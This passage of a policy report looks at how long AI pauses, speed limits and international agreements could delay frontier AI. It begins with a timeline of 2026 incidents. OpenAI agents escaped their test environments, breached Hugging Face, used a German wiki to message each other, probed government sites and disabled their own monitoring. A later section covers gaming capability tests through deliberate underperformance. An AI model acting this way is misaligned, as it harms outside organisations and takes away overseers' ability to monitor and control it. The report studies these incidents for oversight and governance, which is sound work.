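- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, review the agents' behaviour separately.

OpenAI took its first containment measures one day after the alert of 19 July. But there had been several earlier signs of trouble, and the response lag is longer if measured from any of those.

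| Possible first sign | OpenAI's response at the time | Days until containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April: agents write a file to an internal service in a way OpenAI had not intended | None recorded | 91 |
| About 26 May: an internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | None recorded | 55 |
| 27 June: a monitoring alert leads staff to the cybersecurity tests | On-call staff advise that the tests need not stop | 23 |
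| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | Staff take the service offline, repair it and resume the tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 19 July: another alert | OpenAI stops the tests and starts containment | 1 |

April is probably an unfair starting point, since OpenAI may have found that file only later, when it reconstructed events. The later signs are harder to excuse, because staff saw them at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

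OpenAI responded quickly, taking the service offline on 5 July, but its incident managers didn't realise that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Staff therefore fixed only the faults they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. A faster repair would have made little difference, because the managers had misunderstood what happened.

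If the alert of 27 June counts as a usable warning, OpenAI had a 14-day response window before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems. Stopping the tests then might have prevented the attack, or might only have postponed it if staff had made a partial repair and restarted the tests, as they did in July. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the 27 June alert had reached staff well before that.

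On 31 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed OpenAI's finding that the incident had affected more outside organisations than the company first reported (*OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such corrections are not failures as long as companies date them and don't change their claims silently. Waiting for certainty delays disclosure, so readers should expect early reports to contain mistakes.

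### The summer training pause

The attack also led OpenAI to change how it trains models. On 20 July it shut down the computing service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

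Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a second reason for the pause, besides the attack. OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might cross the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. Research continued during the pause, and OpenAI allowed some work to resume under tighter restrictions.

Under a new rule OpenAI had in place by mid-August, its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. If the alert is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

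OpenAI had previously suspended internal use of a model because, in testing, it kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and asked the user. The suspension lasted until OpenAI had built new safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for suspending use and for describing the problem in detail, but argued that extra monitoring doesn't make a misaligned model safe.

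### Cases that took months to surface

In another case, outside researchers disclosed an incident before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents posted on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, from 24 May to 22 June. They left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

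The public heard about the posts 103 days after they began. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks, so slow discovery can explain only part of that delay. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* reproduces a statement in which the company said that it had considered the case similar to others it had already described, and that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's promise to publish a framework for such reporting in the following weeks.

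Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI warned the agencies involved and told the public on 25 September. Transluce, an evaluation organisation, separately reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The department found no evidence that its website was affected.

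Two other cases have only approximate dates. The Australian government received notice in September that a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. Anthropic disclosed in July that incidents in its model tests dated back to April, and it paused some training because of them. A separate six-week delay in its training did not follow an incident. In both cases, the time from the first event to the notice or disclosure could be anywhere from two to four months.

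More cases are likely to emerge. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, which could take months (IANS, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it has found so far.

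### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the August rule, then only weeks old, applied to this alert, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the run.

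OpenAI later extended the halt to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. Condon reports that the decision came hours after the disclosure about government websites, but OpenAI's report attributes it to the incident of 20 September. The company said it would not resume training the model involved.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI made this public on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

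ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began. Counting back from 1 October puts the start of the pause at 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only one training run. If the wider pause began when OpenAI announced it, around 25 September, it lasted about six days.

OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause and decided that it had met them. The pause lasted six or 11 days, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, although OpenAI was repairing its own research systems and nobody had died. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not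 verified this.

New incidents followed soon after training resumed. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two in which agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI dated one to 3 October, discovered the other on 6 October, and disclosed both on 20 October.

### The intervals compared

Times in the table run from the start of each event unless otherwise noted. For the June order, time runs from the letter's arrival because the date of the bypass is unknown.

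| Case and start | Discovery | First containment | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | First change of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Unknown | Same day | Same day | Same day | Order ended on day 18 |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 July | By day 2 at Hugging Face, day 8 at OpenAI | Day 2 by Hugging Face, day 9 by OpenAI | Day 9 | Day 5 by Hugging Face, day 10 by OpenAI | Day 9, tighter limits on research systems |
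| DSEwiki posts, 24 May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Day 103 by researchers, day 104 by OpenAI | Disclosure framework promised on day 104 |
| Medicare portal, June | Unknown | Unknown | 2 to 4 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's test incidents, from April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2 to 4 months | Unknown |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Unknown | About 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | Unknown | By about day 6 | Wider pause by about day 6 |
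| First October monitoring incident, 3 October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Day 17 | Unknown |

Containment was the fastest stage, although the first measures were sometimes incomplete. OpenAI took another nine days after 20 July to find and shut down the last version of the models involved. It could stop them because they ran on computers it controlled, unlike models with published weights.

Discovery was much slower, and outsiders did a lot of it. Hugging Face cut off the attackers six days before the alert that led OpenAI to link its agents to the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during the institute's own tests. In the account OpenAI published, the institute says one possible cause was that nobody had told the agents how they could use their internet access. Reporting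 deadlines start only at discovery, so they would not have made discovery faster.

OpenAI staff had also raised broader security concerns for years, including overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation, says these concerns reached the company's executives and board. One source said that in August OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. The timing suggests that a public incident prompted this move after internal warnings had failed to. However, OpenAI says it regularly checks its tools and keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems.

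Public rule-making was slowest. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, both introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, were still before Congress four months later. The export order took effect within hours, but it applied to only two models and set no general rule. OpenAI issued its 30-minute rule within about a month of the attack. A company can act that quickly because it needs no vote, and it can drop such a rule just as easily.

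At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, AI's time horizon would grow by about half a percent during a one-day containment. It would grow by about 70% in the 103 days before the public heard about DSEwiki, and double in the time the FRONTIER Act had been before Congress. Shortening containment by a few more hours would therefore help much less than finding problems earlier.

### Why the real delays may be longer

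The record leaves out undiscovered incidents. If some of OpenAI's agents did something in May that its review won't uncover until next year, that incident would have the longest discovery time of all, but it can't appear in the table yet. Average discovery times from 2026 are therefore probably too low.

Companies also decide which incidents to publish and when each one started. OpenAI took one day to disclose its part in the attack on Hugging Face if the count starts when it worked out that it was involved, and 56 days if it starts from the first signs its staff noticed. Its August report gives the dates needed to calculate both figures. No such record is available for the Medicare case.

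The harm was also limited. The agents stole private code and data from Hugging Face, but its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies cooperated. A company that expected criminal charges or ruinous damages might be slower to notify the victim.

Pauses are particularly hard to check from outside because training happens inside private data centres. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October but did not announce this until 22 days later. Until then, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still in effect.

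## Pauses and speed limits: how much time each buys

OpenAI decided when to start and end its 2026 pauses. A government could make that decision for every leading company at once, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways: order a full pause, make companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research, bar them from using their newest models for AI research, or set a ceiling on risk.

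The proposals date from August 2026 and followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Pacing means controlling when companies develop AI above a stated level of capability, without necessarily stopping them. The team spent about a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. The team would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and work towards the risk ceiling, which needs the most.

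### A full pause

The simplest pause would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They would still earn money from their chips but couldn't train better models. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require this today with little setup, and sees it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

Auditors inside each company would check that it was using its chips as it claimed. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough without auditors. Either way, checking is fairly simple because any training run breaks the rule.

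Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause. A firm posing as a customer could use a company's models to produce and grade training data, then sell the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Engineers could also keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, so the same chips would do more work when training resumed.

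A strict pause also leaves no computing power for safety experiments. This is a serious drawback because, in both Bostrom's and Gan's models, a delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer. The team would like to reserve some computing power for safety during a pause, but auditors would then have to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable.

### Minimum shares of computing power

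A government could reduce training instead of stopping it. It could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable.

Auditors can confirm fairly easily that a job is for a real customer. The safety share is harder to police, since most research probably makes AI both safer and more capable, and the company knows far more about its research than a regulator does. AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then be paying for work that benefits its rivals.

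But researchers who have to publish everything may avoid using their company's best methods in safety experiments, so the experiments would reveal less about the systems that matter. The team would start with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

The team ran its AI Futures Model with these shares in force from the Automated Coder onwards. It assumed that the published safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as devoting another 5% of computing power to capability research would. This brings the company's effective share for capability research to 10%. In the simulation, the rule adds time, but mostly at relatively low levels of capability.

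A fixed-share rule slows every stage of progress by the same factor, so it adds the most time to the stages that were already slow. Suppose three stages of takeoff would take 12 months, three months and one month at full speed, and the rule makes each take two and a half times as long. It adds 24 months in all, but 18 of those fall in the first stage and only six weeks fall in the last, when the AI is most dangerous.

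The government could tighten the shares as AI improved, as measured by a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on tests of AI research. The team thinks auditors could catch this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

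### Older models only

A third kind of rule limits which models companies can use for AI research. Companies could train models of any size, but for AI research they could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

This age limit affects fast progress much more than slow progress. If capability doubles every 12 months, a nine-month-old model has about 60% of the capability of the newest one. If it doubles every three months, the old model has an eighth, and if it doubles every month, less than a five-hundredth. The limit would itself keep progress from getting that fast. The same pattern appears in AI Futures Project's simulation, where the age limit allows faster progress than the minimum shares do at low capability and slower progress at high capability.

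People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore not mind the rule much, since they expect it to change little. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next model. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of what happens in *AI 2027*.

Auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counts as AI research. The team would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but companies could then relabel capability research as safety research. If that happened too often, the team would drop the exemptions. A regulator would also have to decide how much further training turns an old model into a new one.

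### A ceiling on risk

All these rules slow AI down whether or not doing so makes it safer. AI Futures Project therefore considers a limit on risk itself the best option, if it is workable. Several independent assessors would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the chance that the company's work over a given future period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a ceiling.

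A company could then advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety. It would also have a reason, which a rule about computing power does not provide, to use a safer design that was ten times less efficient, or to withdraw a model it had caught trying to give its successor the wrong goals.

The team's example assumes that getting from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of takeover. It supposes that the ceiling could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that makes 3 × 18 = 54 company-months. If *p* is the risk each company runs in a month and the risks are independent, then:

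1 − (1 − *p*)^54 = 0.40, so *p* ≈ 0.0094

The 40% risk works out at 0.94%, or roughly 1%, per company per month, and the full-speed risk of 75% at about 2.5%. Dividing 40% by 54 gives 0.74%, which is too low because a takeover can happen only once, so each month's risk applies only if it hasn't happened yet.

Companies would take 18 months at full speed but probably longer under a ceiling, so a fixed monthly ceiling would allow more risk in total. The table shows the total if every company runs a risk of exactly 1% a month.

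| Leading companies | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% |

If three companies each kept a monthly risk of 1%, a year's delay would raise their total risk. Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require lowering the ceiling on each company's monthly risk to about 0.6%. New companies joining the frontier would also raise the total, as a longer takeoff would.

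Every input to this calculation is a guess, and the team says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also expects less risk early in takeoff than late, so the ceiling for the worst month would have to be higher than the average. Even 1% is enormous by ordinary standards. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread over a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the outcome would be far worse.

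Nobody yet knows how to measure such a risk to within a percentage point. METR has published an assessment of risks at the leading companies, but it contains no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Such abuse would be easier to hide than under a rule about computing power, because bias in a judgement is hard to prove. The ceiling would also do little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results.

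### When a month is worth most

AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in takeoff, because going too fast is most dangerous then and researchers have more capable AI to help with safety and governance. Bostrom's model often favours a late pause for a similar reason.

The case for waiting is weaker if companies can't protect their models from theft. A pause at a low level of capability limits what a thief can take and gives companies time to improve their security. A government that plans to act at the Automated Coder milestone may also miss its chance, because officials could change their minds or not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it was well past it.

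The team agrees that governments should pace AI aggressively by about that milestone, for which its members' median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about starting aggressive pacing now, which some think is clearly good and others think is neutral or only slightly good. All of them want to try moderate rules immediately, starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%, so that officials and auditors get practice before they need it.

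### How long one country can wait

How much time a government can gain by pausing or slowing AI development depends on who would overtake it. AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave it without new ones.

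These figures imply that China on its own would advance at about half the normal US speed. If it kept to that speed and the United States slowed to a quarter of normal speed instead of halting, the US lead would last two years. In that time the United States would make as much progress as it normally makes in six months. This estimate is optimistic, because Chinese companies would still have newer American models to copy.

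A year is also the limit on total delay, so delays early in takeoff leave less for later. But the United States could speed up again if China drew close, and China might slow down too if its government shared the concern about safety. Better security could even lengthen the lead, since racing ahead gives the United States very little advantage if China can steal each new American model soon after it is finished.

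Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has sorted plans for preventing an AI takeover by how much time and political will they assume:

- **Plan A** assumes a strong international agreement, which might allow ten years or so of slower development.
- **Plan B** assumes that the US government makes a longer lead a national security priority, giving one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C** assumes little government help but a leading company that is willing to spend most of a lead of two to nine months on safety.
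- **Plan D** assumes that the leading company won't give up much of its lead, so a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

Greenblatt expects a lower risk of takeover when there is more time, and AI Futures Project estimates that an extra year would substantially reduce the risk if the United States used it wisely. Comparing the plans doesn't isolate the effect of time, though, because a government that would sign the agreement in Plan A would also spend more on safety and security, which accounts for some of the lower risk.

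### Compute overhang

After a pause, companies may be able to advance faster than before. If they keep buying chips during the pause but can't use them for training, they build up a compute overhang, which AI Futures Project compares to dry tinder.

Suppose a company's computing power keeps growing 4.5-fold a year during a pause, the rate at which the largest training runs have grown. A training run that took 90 days before the pause would take 20 days after one year and about four and a half days after two. This is one reason the team worries more about overhang under international agreements, which could last years or decades, than under a domestic pause of a year at most.

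Renting the chips to customers doesn't remove the overhang, since a company can move them back to training once the rule ends, and the revenue may pay for more. The minimum shares have a similar weakness, because a company that raised capability research from 5% to 50% of its computing power would immediately have ten times as much for that research without buying more chips.

Regulators could reduce the danger of a sudden jump in training by lifting limits gradually. Under a risk ceiling, assessors should count such a jump as a risk in itself. Neither safeguard helps if a pause ends because one party withdraws.

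### Amodei's waiting period

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading companies made proposals. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for evaluators inside every leading company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments, including China's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time for safety research. He also insisted that China must not overtake the United States, and supported export controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft.

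Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. According to Tech Trenches, a software practitioner's blog, it exempts work on alignment, security and safety.

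A waiting period limits how many times a year AI can help build a better AI that then helps build the next. The table compares waiting periods of different lengths, including the nine-month age limit. The last column shows how much the time horizon would normally grow during one wait, based on METR's doubling time of 131 days.

| Rule | Wait | Most generations a year | Normal growth during one wait |
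|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 26 | 8% |
| Amodei's proposed law, shortest wait | 60 days | 6 | 37% |
| Amodei's proposed law, longest wait | 90 days | 4 | 61% |
| AI Futures Project's age limit | 9 months | 1.3 | 4.3-fold |

Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. A limit of 26 generations a year, or one every two weeks, would therefore block only a loop much faster than today's, though that is the kind Amodei fears.

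The wait delays a company by less than its full length, because the company can keep using its older models in the meantime. If a new model would make research 20% faster, 14 days without it set the company back a little over two days, and 90 days set it back 15. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delays are seven days and 45. So the rule delays companies little while AI contributes little to AI research, and more as that contribution grows.

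There is some evidence that the contribution is already large at Anthropic. METR worked inside the company from August to October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. However, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

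Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. It moved the planned start from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

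That is a fair measure of the commercial cost, but not much of a guide to safety. Amodei hoped to gain at least a year, and six weeks is less than an eighth of that. His larger aim, two years, also depends on China, because on AI Futures Project's figures the United States probably couldn't wait that long alone.

Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined, since authoritarian states would then not get ahead. Mowshowitz also says Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would realise that it could no longer build AI safely.

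### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's proposals tie the length of a delay to progress in safety instead of a fixed schedule. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring AI progress by how well a model predicts text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction scores zero. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The probabilities below follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

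| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More such abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. One condition might be finding a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A further limit with its own condition would follow. He expects AI to speed up advances in pretraining perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that its help with safety research will keep pace.

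The agreement causes no delay if researchers meet the condition before any model reaches the limit, and the limit becomes permanent if they never meet it. Bostrom's calculations support making the length of the wait depend on research results in this way. But companies would have to agree in advance on what counts as success, because otherwise they would be under great commercial pressure to declare it early.

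There is also no limit yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, not his proposed ceiling.

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI measured its scores on a fixed sample of its internal code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so −ln(*q*) summed over all tokens is 100 for both. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first scores 1.0 per token and the second 0.77. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would make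 the scores comparable, as long as the companies used the same text and none had trained on it.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 has a far longer time horizon. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models far more capable through reinforcement learning. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges both this problem and the comparison problem, and proposes combining perplexity with other measurements.

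Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over the older approach of limiting training compute. If a company learns to train the same model with half the chips, a compute limit no longer stops it, but a perplexity limit still does because the model's perplexity is unchanged. Perplexity also seems to track the safety problem that OpenAI wants to solve first. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

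Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea a general principle on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises OpenAI's two principles. One is that the limits should change over time, because even an AI with the right goals could escape human control. The other is that companies should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the AI.

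In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right about the statement as it stands, because nobody can break a limit that has no number. Altman himself described it as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI did publish its perplexity scores at some commercial cost, and other companies would need figures like these to negotiate a real limit.

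### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November date and won't see the day training starts. Only Anthropic can say whether the delay happened and when the company is ready to end it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly.

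Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing provides slightly better evidence. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something changed. The filing doesn't show that the delay made anything safer.

The 14-day wait may be harder to check than the training delay, because an auditor would have to see which jobs used the new model and decide which counted as safety work. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had the access Amodei promised. Zvi says companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects companies to game risk reports, since Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and keeps its own separate policy.

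### Who pays for going slower

If one company slows down alone, its rivals gain. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. A law would solve this within the United States, and the minimum shares would apply equally to every leading company. They would still be a greater burden for a company short of computing power.

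A waiting period might burden smaller rivals more, as might the testing rules that Amodei proposed in June, and Tech Trenches points to Anthropic's $81 billion November stock offering. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small ones until they tried to catch up. A wait that covered only models that advance the frontier would burden the leader most, because companies behind it could keep using their newest models for research.

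The timing also made people suspicious. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after the listing, and Anthropic's shares rose that day, though index funds were also buying them. In October Politico had reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state rules, including parts of a California law that Anthropic had supported.

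Two days after that report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state laws. Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. However, he named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

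## International agreements: how long they take and what they require

A country that slows AI development alone can keep doing so only until a rival is about to overtake it, which for the United States probably means a year or two. If an agreement slows the rival as well, the delay can last as long as the agreement holds and each side can catch the other cheating. But an agreement takes longer to arrange than a domestic rule, because countries that distrust each other need a way to check compliance before they give anything up.

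*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, describes such an agreement year by year, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than it would otherwise arrive. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared the plan with the alternatives, assuming each begins in early 2029. The figures below come from Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the plan.

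| Course of action | Time from the Automated Coder to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agreement with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's AI projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| US rules without an agreement | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
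| Race at almost full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers. By these numbers, an agreement would add five years to the one-year race, and US rules would add six months. Multiplied by the odds of each happening, the average added time is two to nine months for an agreement and two weeks to a month and a half for US rules. An agreement may therefore deserve effort even though it is unlikely, but these numbers don't show how much that effort would raise the odds.

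Governments don't have to choose between domestic rules and an international agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious US rules would make such a deal easier to get.

### How Plan A unfolds

In the scenario that the plan tries to avoid, US companies automate coding in early 2030. AI software research runs 25 times as fast as today by mid-2030 and about 2,000 times as fast by the end of that year. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031.

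In Plan A's story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the datacentres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that several shocks like Claude Mythos Preview have convinced the government that it can't control AI while the race continues. In 2029 the president proposes a deal. China accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

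| Year | Step | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies declare large purchases and sales of AI chips, and each country inspects the other's datacentres | Sales records and trained inspectors |
| 2029 | All new training stops, while existing models keep running | Devices that can tell whether a datacentre is training a model |
| 2030 | Training resumes, with almost all research in the open | Better monitoring, and regulators who can judge whether a model is safe |
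| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability | A way to decide when to raise it |
| By 2034 | Each country can destroy the other's new computing power | Datacentres in places the rival can reach |
| 2035 | Capability stops rising once AI matches top experts in every field | Datacentres that the AI can't escape from |
| 2040 | Companies cautiously resume work towards superintelligence | AI that people have good reason to trust |

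Only the first two steps have to be ready before the crisis. The training pause gives engineers and officials time to prepare the rest, so the checks in the first year can be crude as long as they are simple to carry out.

### Verification and cheating

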